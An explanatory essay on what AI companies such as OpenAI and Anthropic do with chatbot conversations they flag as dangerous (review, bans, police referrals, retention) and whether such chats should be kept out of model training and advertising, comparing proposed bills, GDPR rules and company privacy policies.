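# Should dangerous requests that an AI refuses or reports be kept out of training data and advertising?

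## What happens to a dangerous request after the AI refuses it

Companies train AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help with killing people. After a refusal, the company may still have a record of the exchange. Software can flag that record as suspicious, an employee can read it, and the company can close the account or call the police. The record is also the kind of text that companies use to improve their models, and it can reveal things about the user that an advertiser would pay to know.

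In a closed loop, the company uses the record of a dangerous request only to handle the danger it shows, not for general training or advertising. The term covers several related proposals. Whether a closed loop is feasible or desirable depends on what companies do with dangerous conversations now.

A novelist writing a thriller might ask a chatbot how a man could sneak a weapon into a crowded concert hall, and a man who intends to do it might type nearly the same question. At first, the company has little besides the words and the account to tell the two apart.

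### From the request to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such a request in ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 28 April, days after its chief executive apologised to Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a school shooting took place. It is OpenAI's account of its own work and gives no counts or error rates.

The model responds first. OpenAI trains it to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to continue discussing violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, without operational detail. The company acknowledges that people also talk about violence in fiction, so the novelist probably gets a partial answer, with something about the guards and the crowd but no method. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that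 ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's reason for asking, which includes modeling a novel's plot on a real attack.

Automated systems check the conversation separately. Some are safety classifiers, models that score conversations for signs of misuse or danger. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. These systems flag conversations that may break the rules or that show signs of danger. They analyse behaviour as well as text, and OpenAI stresses that some risks appear only over a long conversation or across several.

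ChatGPT carries that context forward using "safety summaries", short notes drawn from earlier chats. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe responses improved by 52% in test cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary can affect the answers a user gets in later, unrelated chats.

Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag as low risk, find a violation or a sign that the user may carry out an act of violence, or pass the case up for closer review. OpenAI says it has people do this because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. The novelist should be cleared at this stage, since twelve chapters of a thriller look different from twelve weeks of grievances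 against a named employer, but only because a stranger reads her chapters.

If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI revokes access. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. Under the October changes, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens repeatedly.

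Staff investigate a limited subset of cases more deeply, rating the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Passing a user's identity or conversation to the police or another authority is called a referral.

OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible and does not require a target, a means and a time, because a user may pose an imminent danger without spelling out all three in a chat. The invented pair shows why this is sensible. The novelist's draft may contain all three elements, down to the hour of the concert, while the attacker may mention none of them. In that case, a rigid checklist would flag the novelist and miss the attacker. But flexible criteria leave the decision to judgement, and outsiders cannot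 check it because OpenAI has not published the structured criteria it refers to in its account.

Referrals to law enforcement are rare relative to the number of users. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly fifteen a week, from a service that had 800 million weekly users a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no count of the arrests or charges that followed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company also didn't give the number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out what share of flags lead to a ban, or what share of bans lead to a police referral.

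OpenAI handles child sexual abuse material separately, reporting it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. A report may include information about the user as well as the material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company announced in November 2026 that people who try to find such material will first receive a warning, have the flagged conversation removed and face a 24-hour pause. Repeated violations may lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI may still keep its own copy of a conversation removed from ChatGPT.

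### Refusing, flagging and reporting are separate decisions

In OpenAI's process, the model refuses requests, a separate monitoring system flags them, and staff decide whether to report them. Any of these can happen without the others. A model may refuse a clumsy but innocent question that no classifier would flag. It may also respond kindly to someone venting about a colleague, without refusing anything, while a classifier flags the same messages as a threat.

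Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on two conversations that the company reported to police, treats flagging a conversation, reading it, judging it and contacting police as separate governance decisions. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's published policies cover what the company may do, but not who does it, how fast or against what threshold. He also asks what happens to the conversations that "don't make the cut".

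That last question matters a great deal for a closed loop, and OpenAI's April account does not answer it either. Reviewers may dismiss a flag, but the account does not explain how long the company keeps the conversation or what else it may do with it. The case for protection is strongest for dismissed conversations like the novelist's, because they showed no danger.

Because refusing and flagging are separate, a promise to keep "refused requests" out of training would miss every conversation that the model answered but a classifier flagged. It would also cover many refused requests that nobody considered dangerous. A rule based on flags would come closer to covering the conversations that staff read and sometimes report.

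### When the danger is to the user

OpenAI handles talk of suicide and self-harm differently, and on a far larger scale. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for self-harm, shows local crisis lines and encourages users to reach out to other people. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

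OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parents cannot read the conversations. These notices at first concerned only the teenager's own safety. In July, OpenAI extended them to cover linked teen accounts that it has shut down over violent threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). In August, it was planning alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

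Adults have had an optional version since 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user names one adult, who must accept within a week. If the monitoring systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team then reviews the case and aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but includes no transcript.

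OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, lists talk of suicide as the trigger, while the launch post used the broader term "self-harm". The page also promises that no person will review a conversation under this feature unless ChatGPT has told the user that a notice may follow. OpenAI's April account of violence cases makes no such promise, so the novelist may never learn that anyone read her chapters.

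*When the Chat Window Watches Back*, an editorial from a company that sells a rival tool to schools, calls the feature monitoring, even if it is well meant. That description is fair, because software has to scan conversations to decide when to send an alert. But the feature also shows that a company can send an alert while sharing very little of what the user wrote.

### Four ways out

A flagged conversation can leave the safety process in four ways.

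General training means using conversations to improve the model everyone uses. If the novelist's chat is included, her unpublished plot helps shape replies to strangers. Companies have different policies on this, and Anthropic has separate rules for flagged chats.

A refused request could also reach an advertising system. *When the Chat Window Watches Back* reports that in December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see. This shows that a very large company uses chats for advertising, but not that it includes flagged conversations.

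Some access by staff or vendors is unavoidable because somebody has to review the flagged conversation. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. The conversation leaves the safety process when people with no part in handling the danger can open it, such as an engineer looking for test data or a contractor labeling text for another project.

The last is disclosure to the state. The company can volunteer the information in a referral, or the authorities can request it. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, effective 1 January 2026, the company discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A company that decides not to refer the novelist may still have to produce her conversation later, if it has kept it.

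### Three versions of a closed loop

Under a strict loop, the company uses the flagged conversation only to judge the danger and respond to it. This gives the novelist the most privacy, but it also means the company can't use her conversation to correct the classifier that wrongly flagged her. The classifier may well flag the next novelist too.

A safety-only loop relaxes the rule at that one point by letting the company use flagged conversations to improve its classifiers or refusals, and for nothing else. The novelist's chat becomes a useful example of a false alarm, but it stays on the company's systems longer and more people handle it. A classifier is a separate model, so the text used to train it need not reach the chatbot. But refusals are part of the chatbot's own behavior, so using flagged conversations to improve them means training the model that answers everyone on those conversations.

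Anonymised reuse lets the company use a conversation for any later purpose, provided it first alters the text so that no one can reasonably link it to a person again. OpenAI plans something like this on a small scale. It has promised "anonymized examples" of violence-related harm in a safety report due in early 2027. Replacing a name with a code that the company can reverse is only pseudonymisation, which doesn't meet the standard. Even deleting the name may not be enough to anonymise the novelist's conversation, because once her book is published, anyone who has read it could recognise the plot.

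All of these versions leave open whether a company should report dangerous requests to the police. A report sends the request outside the loop, so a strictly closed loop would forbid a call that might stop an attacker. Most people would presumably want the company to make that call, and would count it as handling the danger. But then a company can keep every flagged conversation away from its training data and its advertisers and still send some of them to the police. Anonymising the reports does not help, because police can do little with a warning about a planned attack if they cannot find out who wrote it.

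## The proposals and the arguments for and against them

The proposals closest to a closed loop come from a law professor in France, who wants companies to change their products, and from American privacy groups and legislators, who want to change the law. Almost all of these proposals protect chats in general but make an exception for safety work, so how well they protect a flagged chat depends mostly on how that exception is worded.

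### Separate controls and a "Sealed Mode"

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and settings of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and made ten recommendations. He complains that labels such as "help improve" cover very different uses of a chat, including training the next model, debugging the app and tuning a safety classifier. He wants companies to separate training, product analytics and safety in their settings and disclosures. He does not want to end safety monitoring, but a company that had to name each use separately would find it harder to train its general model on a novelist's chapters and call that safety work.

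He also wants companies to tell users, "where feasible", when a chat goes to a human reviewer. Failing that, users should at least get a log showing what kind of staff had access and how this affects how long the company keeps the chat. Of the proposals discussed here, only this one deals expressly with chats that a company has picked out for review. An immediate notice would also warn the attacker, but a company could mostly avoid this by notifying users only after its reviewers had dismissed the flag. The novelist would then be told, while the attacker would be told only if the reviewers had misjudged him.

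Christakis's main proposal is Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for conversations that would do unusual harm if they leaked, starting with those about health. The company would not train on these chats, use them for advertising or pull them at random for quality checks, and it would delete them quickly. Staff could open one only in exceptional cases, and each access would be logged in a record that nobody can alter. With the user's permission, the chatbot could remember her medical conditions and medicines, but only inside the sealed part.

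Sealed Mode looks similar to a closed loop, but it covers different conversations. The novelist couldn't use it for her thriller, because the sealed part would refuse or redirect anything unrelated to health. Christakis wants that limit so that people can't use Sealed Mode to hide abuse. Automated checks would still run, and they could send a chat to a person if they found a severe enough warning sign. The ban on training also has "narrow, defined safety exceptions". So Sealed Mode protects a chat until somebody has reason to worry about it, which is when a closed loop would start. Christakis sets no separate rule for what the company may do with the chat after that.

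However, a company could easily apply the protections he lists, including the bans on training and advertising and the access log, to every chat it flags. Users would not have to choose a special mode in advance, which few would think to do before asking about a concert hall.

### The model bill and its relatives

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) is a model bill for legislators to adopt, written by Winters, Williams and Bouffard, who work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, more than 70 organisations support the bill, and legislators introduced it in seven states in 2026.

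The model bill covers every user's chats and does not mention flagged ones. A company could not use a chat to decide whether to show the user an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it. This goes further than a ban on targeting people by profile because it also rules out matching advertisements to the current conversation. The company could not sell chats or train on minors' chats. It could train on an adult's chats only if the adult agreed to a separate, specific request. It would have to delete chats after five years unless the law required otherwise, and users could sue for at least $5,000 per violation.

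The safety exception is in the definition of "training", which excludes testing for risks of harm to users and changing a model to address those risks. A company could therefore use the novelist's chat without her consent to adjust the model's refusals, but would need her consent to use it to make the model a better writer. This is roughly a safety-only loop, but it has a gap, because a novelist who agrees to general training agrees for all her chats, including any that a classifier flags.

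The June version of the bill also gives flagged users less protection from profiling than the January one. In January, Winters and colleagues restricted the profiling of a user's personality and behaviour, but in June they restricted only "emotional profiling", meaning inferences about a user's emotions and vulnerabilities. A label such as "interested in weapons" describes behaviour, so the June limit probably doesn't cover it. Even so, the company still couldn't use the novelist's chats to choose her advertisements, and the June version cut the time a company could keep chats from ten years to five.

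The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representative Valerie Foushee introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, follows the model bill closely on advertising, consent to training and the five-year limit. It adds a duty to delete a user's chats on request, with no exception for flagged chats. On its own, that duty would let an attacker erase the record of his planning.

The strictest rule is in the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), but it protects only users whom the company knows, or should know, to be under 18. Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill in March. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced it on 5 August after removing users' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Under the August text, a company could use what a minor types only to produce an answer and to identify and address risks of harm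 to users. It could not advertise to minors through the chatbot at all. The bill also seems to rule out anonymised reuse, because removing a teenager's name from a chat in order to reuse the text would itself be a use for another purpose.

Other bills address some of the same issues. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes state bills that would ban companies from selling chats or using them for advertising, and a smaller group, including bills in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont, that would restrict training. Fairplay told Maryland legislators that opponents of a bill there had singled out its ban on using chats for targeted advertising. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed several of the bills before the Senate committee in August, including Markey's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate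 Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*.

Rules for minors also create a privacy problem. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* criticises another Senate bill, which would ban targeted advertising based on minors' data, arguing that adults would have to hand over identifying information to prove their age. A rule that applied to flagged chats whatever the user's age would avoid this problem, because the company would only need to know that it had flagged the chat.

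### Harm to users, or harm to anyone?

The model bill and the Senate bill both make their exceptions for harm "to users". The drafters were evidently thinking about suicide, emotional dependence and manipulation. Their wording is a poor fit for threats to other people, such as a planned attack on a concert, where the potential victims may never have used the chatbot.

If "users" is read narrowly, the Senate bill would bar a company from scanning a sixteen-year-old's chats for a plan to attack his classmates. A court would presumably avoid that result, perhaps by reasoning that the classmates are chatbot users too. The model bill defines a user as "any natural person, regardless of age", which taken literally covers everyone, whether or not they use a chatbot, though the drafters probably meant only to include users of all ages. Replacing "users" with "any person" would remove the ambiguity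 in both bills.

The Senate bill has a similar problem with profiling. It bans companies from classifying a minor's personality and behaviour, and unlike the model bill's ban, this one has no exception for safety. OpenAI's reviewers look for patterns in a user's behaviour over time, and a court could well call that profiling.

Neither the model bill nor Foushee's bill would clearly stop companies from referring users to the police. Winters and colleagues present their model bill as preventing companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant, but the clause only restricts what a government can compel. A company could still voluntarily hand over a chat, as OpenAI does when it refers a user to the police.

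### Why flagged chats might deserve special protection

Suppose a company has a stranger read the novelist's chat, and stores it for longer than usual, because it might show a planned attack. Only the danger justifies this. If the company then uses the chat to sell advertising, it profits from access it got to protect her and others. One can object to that and still think the company was right to read the chat.

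European law has a rule along these lines, called purpose limitation. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what the company must weigh before it reuses data for a new purpose without consent or a law that allows it:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
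- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

Using the novelist's request to correct the classifier that wrongly flagged her would probably pass this test, because the purposes are closely related and the company can remove her name. Using it to choose which advertisements she sees would probably fail. General training is harder to judge, because its link to safety is weak but the consequences for her may be small if the company anonymises the text well.

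The company, however, originally collected the chat to answer her, not for safety, and its privacy policy may already have named model training as a purpose. In that case training is not a new purpose, and the company only needs a legal basis for it. Article 5 also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, and an AI company could describe much of its work as research. Purpose limitation is therefore most useful for restricting the use of records the company created because of the danger, such as the flag, the risk score and the reviewer's notes. Keeping her own words out of training would require a stricter rule than the GDPR's.

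A second reason for special protection is that a flag can mark somebody as a possible criminal. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts data about "criminal convictions and offences". A company may process such data only under official control, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice held in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) that Article 10 covers information about criminal proceedings even if no court established the offence. It is less clear that it also covers a flag, because a classifier's score is very different from criminal proceedings, and in many dangerous requests nobody has committed an offence yet. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 goes further and includes alleged offences.

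Article 10 might cover a flag for a threat, or for seeking images of child abuse, because the request itself may be a crime. It probably doesn't cover the novelist, since nobody alleges that she has done anything. If so, it oddly gives the most protection to the users whom the company has most reason to suspect. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't protect the novelist either. It bans advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, and Christakis stresses that users cannot waive the ban by consenting. But the ban covers data about matters such as health, religion and politics, not suspicion of crime.

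The moral argument from suspicion is better than the legal one. A convicted person has at least had a trial, but the novelist can't contest a flag she doesn't know about. If the label leaks, an employer is unlikely to ask how accurate the classifier was.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues more generally that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting, rather than on whether it stays secret. A suitable flow depends on who shares the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If a patient tells her doctor about her drinking, the doctor may tell a specialist but would break the norms of medicine by telling her employer.

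This explains how someone could accept a referral and still object to an advertisement. A company shows the novelist's chat to a reviewer on the understanding that he will judge the danger. An advertising system would use it for a different purpose. Similarly, professional norms may allow a doctor to warn others about a dangerous patient but not to sell the patient's name to a marketing firm.

The norms for chatbots, however, are new and unsettled. People who describe their symptoms treat the chatbot like a doctor, while the terms of service are closer to a search engine's. Christakis concedes that the evidence on what users expect is limited. Nissenbaum's approach is still useful, because a new flow of information can also be judged by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Advertising based on flagged chats serves those purposes badly, since it could make writers avoid the subject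 and drive away people whose messages would have given a warning. General training serves them better, as it may improve the service for the novelist herself.

The last argument is that if flagged chats are worth money, the company has a reason to flag more of them. EPIC (2026) makes a related argument in a letter supporting the Youth AI Privacy Act, saying that a ban on targeted advertising would weaken the business case for addictive and manipulative chatbots. Christakis adds that advertising gives companies a reason to keep chats longer. Neither claims that companies flag chats for profit, and advertising alone seems unlikely to make them do so, because they have to pay staff to review many of the flags and few brands want to appear next to a question about smuggling weapons.

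The argument is stronger for training. Christakis reports that Anthropic may use flagged chats for its safety models and safety research even when the user has opted out of general training. A flag can therefore let the company use text that it otherwise could not, and flags become more useful to the company as it counts more kinds of work as safety. A strict loop would remove the incentive to flag chats for this reason, while a safety-only loop would leave some of it. Anonymised reuse would remove little of it if a flag let the company anonymise and reuse a chat that the user had kept out of training.

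### Classifiers need examples

A strict loop would stop the company from using the novelist's chat to correct its classifier. Invented examples may be a good enough substitute. If they aren't, innocent users would keep their privacy but face more false alarms.

The objection does not affect the safety-only loop, which was designed to meet it, and the model bill and the Senate bill contain exceptions that evidently reflect the same point. Anonymised reuse only partly meets the objection. The details that would identify the novelist, such as her earlier chapters and her hero's name, also show that she is writing fiction. A company that removes them may be left with a chat that looks like the attacker's.

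### Auditors need records

An auditor checking how often a company's reviewers are wrong would want to read a sample of flagged chats and check each decision. A strict loop, read literally, prevents this, because an audit doesn't handle the danger in any particular chat. A safety-only loop also prevents it if the company may use the chats only to improve its classifiers and refusals. Anonymised reuse allows the audit, but the auditor sees only edited text, without the user's account or other chats, so she could not tell whether the company had banned the right person.

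The simplest reply is to name auditors among the people who may see the chats. Christakis proposes something similar for Sealed Mode, a periodic independent review of who has opened which chats. He says that without some outside check, the name would be little more than a marketing label. He leaves open whether the check should come from a technical standard, a certificate or a regulator.

An access log would reveal that an engineer had browsed flagged chats out of curiosity. But an auditor would have to read the chats to judge the reviewers' decisions, because the log shows only when a reviewer opened and closed a chat, not what it contained. This means one more stranger would read the novelist's chapters, which seems justified to find out whether the reviewers are making good decisions.

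### A sealed process can hide failures

A company that had ignored a credible threat could use its users' privacy as an excuse not to discuss it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) supports this concern, although it is about children's safety rather than sealed records. Companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and large AI companies kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group wants a legal duty of care towards minors, published results of safety tests, and a clear route to the courts.

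Outsiders can discover some failures without seeing users' chats. The same article cites Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October after finding that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Anyone can test a chatbot by typing to it, but testing the people who handle referrals is much harder, because the police might investigate a researcher who faked a murder plot to see whether the company reported it.

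Companies could publish how many chats they flag, dismiss and refer, and how many accounts they ban. These counts contain nothing about the novelist, so any version of the loop could allow them. An outsider could learn from them that a company dismisses, say, 99% of its flags, but would need the records themselves to judge whether it should have. The objection is therefore strongest against the strict loop, especially if the company deletes each chat once it has closed the case, because it would then routinely destroy the evidence of its own mistakes.

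### Victims may need the evidence

People hurt at the concert might want to sue a company that had seen the plan and done nothing. They would need the attacker's chat, the flag and the reviewer's notes. An anonymised copy would help them little, because they would have to show who wrote the chat. The model bill gives users a right to copies of their own chats, which helps a user who sues the company but not someone attacked by another user.

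A company can seal a chat without deleting it and still produce it for a court, which partly answers the objection. The objection still applies to quick deletion, which people who favour a strict loop will often want as well. Longer storage has its own risks, since hackers can steal whatever the company keeps and the police can demand it.

The least bad solution is probably to keep every flagged chat in sealed storage for a fixed period, even if reviewers dismissed it. Another option is to keep chats that led to a ban or a referral and quickly delete the ones that reviewers dismissed. But the victims' best case against the company may rest on a chat that its reviewers wrongly dismissed, and at the time that chat would look as harmless to the company as the novelist's. The disadvantage of storing every flagged chat is that the company would keep the novelist's plot for months or years in case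 the reviewers were wrong about her.

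## What company policies say about training on flagged conversations

Users of Anthropic's Claude can turn off the use of their chats for training, but the setting does not cover chats that Anthropic's systems flag. If the novelist turns it off and then asks about the concert hall, Anthropic may still train some of its models on that conversation. The exception is in the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows that policy alongside the January version. It still lists the exception in the 10 September version, which it captured in late October.

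A privacy policy sets out what a company permits itself to do, which may be much more than it does. Anthropic could train on nearly all of its flagged chats or hardly any without violating its policy. The wording still matters because users agree to it and regulators can hold the company to it.

### Anthropic's exception for flagged chats

Even if a user opts out, Anthropic will use their chats for "model improvement" when they are "flagged for safety review". It does so to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance AI safety research. The first two purposes fit a policy of using flagged chats only for safety, but the third is much broader. In the same policy, Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety company that builds "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", so it could count much of its ordinary work on Claude as safety research.

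The sentence is also ambiguous. The three purposes may limit what Anthropic does with a flagged chat, or they may only explain why it reviews the chat. If they only explain the review, the sentence doesn't rule out using the novelist's chapters for general training.

The first reading is more likely because another clause is narrower. There, Anthropic says it uses flagged content to train "trust and safety internal classification and generative models" after separating the content from the user's ID, a step it can reverse. Unlike a classifier, a generative model writes text, as Claude does. Anthropic doesn't explain what these internal models are for, but it might, for instance, use one to write dangerous requests for testing a classifier.

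Anthropic's help pages are more reassuring. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use flagged chats to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* has the same wording, and neither page mentions safety research as a purpose. The company's Consumer Terms, which ConductAtlas also archives, are closer to the privacy policy, but refer to "model training" where the policy has the vaguer "model improvement". A cautious user should go by the terms and the policy, because she accepts both when she opens an account.

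She can't learn from any of this what will get a chat flagged. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out* makes this complaint about the version in force in May 2026, and the July version doesn't fix the problem. If anything, it makes the category larger. In January, the clause on user IDs covered content flagged for "potentially violating our Usage Policy", and since July it has also covered content flagged as harmful. Somebody who tells Claude that he wants to die has probably broken no rule, but a classifier could well flag his message as harmful.

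The July version changed only the numbering of the exception to the opt-out. ConductAtlas's automated summary incorrectly describes the exception as expanded.

Companies have a good reason to make some exception to the training opt-out, because classifiers need examples and someone planning an attack can opt out as easily as anyone else. That reason doesn't justify using flagged chats for safety research in general.

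The novelist could also give up her opt-out by accident. If Claude refuses her request, she might press the thumbs-down button thinking she is reporting only that answer. Anthropic then removes her user ID, stores the entire conversation, including every chapter in it, for up to five years, and may train its models on it.

Anthropic also promises not to use Claude's incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user allows training, but it doesn't say whether that promise covers flagged chats. It could train a separate safety classifier on an incognito chat and still say it hadn't used the chat to improve Claude.

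### How long Anthropic keeps flagged chats

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes an ordinary chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If its automated systems have flagged the chat as violating the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

So a flag can keep a deleted chat on file about twenty-four times as long. The automated flag triggers the longer period, and Anthropic gives no shorter one for chats that a reviewer later clears. Anthropic can therefore keep conversations that don't lead to a police report for as long as those that do, which partly answers Brinsa's question about what happens to them.

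The seven-year period for scores is harder to defend than the two-year period for text. Once the text is gone, Anthropic may keep the score for the novelist's chat for another five years. If the chat was scored as dangerous, neither an auditor nor a reviewer looking into a later flag could tell whether that score was wrong. A simple fix would be to delete the score with the text, or to mark it as dismissed when a reviewer clears the chat.

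Anthropic also reserves the right to keep any chat past these limits to comply with the law, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". The last reason could apply to almost any flagged chat.

If the novelist had allowed training, Anthropic could keep a copy of her ordinary chats for up to five years without her ID attached, which is longer than it keeps the text of a flagged chat. A user who opts out and is never flagged gets the best protection. Anthropic also promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but it makes this promise while explaining the ordinary training setting and doesn't say whether the promise covers flagged chats.

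Storing a chat for two years may help reviewers looking for patterns and victims who need evidence, but Anthropic doesn't need to train on it for either purpose.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's rule for flagged chats has loosened since 2023, though not with every revision. The dates below are when each archived version took effect.

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, effective 8 July 2023, comes closest to limiting training on flagged conversations to safety purposes. Anthropic usually trained on users' chats only with their permission and in de-identified form. As an exception, it could train "classification models for trust and safety purposes" without asking. The exception did not mention generative models or safety research.

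By 13 May 2024, the exception was longer. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) ruled out training on a user's chats unless the user had opted in or reported the material, or the chats had been flagged. It allowed Anthropic to use flagged chats to improve how it detected violations and enforced its rules, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". A later clause also let the company train "internal generative models" on flagged content, without limiting those models to safety work. The next version of the *Privacy Policy* (2024), dated 5 June, kept both clauses and changed only the name of the rules that the company enforces.

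Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective 19 February, repeated the exception and slightly tightened the later clause by moving a few words. "Trust and safety" now seems to describe the generative models as well as the classifiers. Anthropic still uses this wording.

That autumn, Anthropic began to train on ordinary chats unless users opted out. The change took effect on 8 October, after Anthropic postponed it from 28 September. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the switch for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, and noted that the new opt-out did not cover flagged chats.

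By January 2026, Anthropic had removed the mention of the trust and safety team from the exception and added safety research as a purpose. It had also changed the wording on flagged chats from "may use or analyze" to "will use". These edits probably came with the autumn rewrite, because Anthropic described its other changes in that period as minor or as additions on unrelated points.

Users were unlikely to notice the new rule for flagged chats. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises each revision, and none of the summaries from 2025 or 2026 mentions the rule. In the July 2026 summary, the company assures users that "you can control whether your conversations are used" to improve its models, but this isn't true for flagged chats.

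The missing mention of the team matters less than it may seem, because the old wording was never a strict limit. The word "including" made the team's models an example of what Anthropic could train. But the old wording did tie the training to detection and enforcement, and an outside auditor could ask which models had learned from flagged chats and which team used those models. It is much harder to show that a project isn't AI safety research, particularly when the company running the project decides what to call it.

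In July 2026, Anthropic also added scientific research to the legal grounds it lists for improving its services and conducting research. The GDPR makes allowance for research, so the new ground may help Anthropic justify reusing chats in Europe, including flagged ones.

### What the other companies' policies allow

The most thorough comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University. It covers the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. The researchers started with each company's main policy and followed its links, then opened a new account with each chatbot to collect what a user would see while signing up or changing settings. This gave them 28 documents. They coded the documents by hand because language models might make errors, and a colleague checked each person's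 work. Most of their categories came from California's privacy law.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, including Anthropic, which had announced its switch to that default before they published. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the company's written policies did not discuss AI training. Companies generally leave business customers' chats out of training unless those customers agree, so the novelist would have more privacy if she worked for a publisher with a corporate account.

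King and colleagues' most relevant finding on flagged chats is that all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. However, their summary table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Both statements can be true if the other three companies limit how long they keep ordinary chats but allow themselves to keep particular ones longer, as Anthropic does for chats it needs to "combat violations".

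The study was not designed to compare flagged chats, and its tables have no row for them. It also leaves out xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, cover xAI, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but ask broader questions about users' rights and welfare. They searched the companies' websites in December 2025 and found that all four use personal data for training.

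The table below combines these studies with Anthropic's own documents. The Anthropic row reflects its policy and help pages in 2026, the xAI row reflects the December 2025 search, and the others mostly describe policies from May 2025, which the companies may have changed since. "Not established" means the studies don't settle the point, so the company may still have a rule.

| Company | Can users opt out of training? | Can the company train on flagged or reviewed chats after an opt-out? | How long does it keep chats? | Is safety use separate from general training? |
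|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if flagged | Deleted chats: 30 days. Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Classifier scores: up to 7 years | Partly. The policy names safety purposes, but they include "AI safety research" |
| OpenAI | Yes | Not established | Some chats indefinitely. Temporary chats: 30 days | Not established |
| Google | Yes, but the route is unclear | Not established | 18 months by default. Chats read by reviewers: 3 years | Not established. Reviewers read some chats for training |
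| Meta | No clear route | No clear opt-out to begin with | No fixed limit | Not established |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not established | Not indefinitely, but the period is not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

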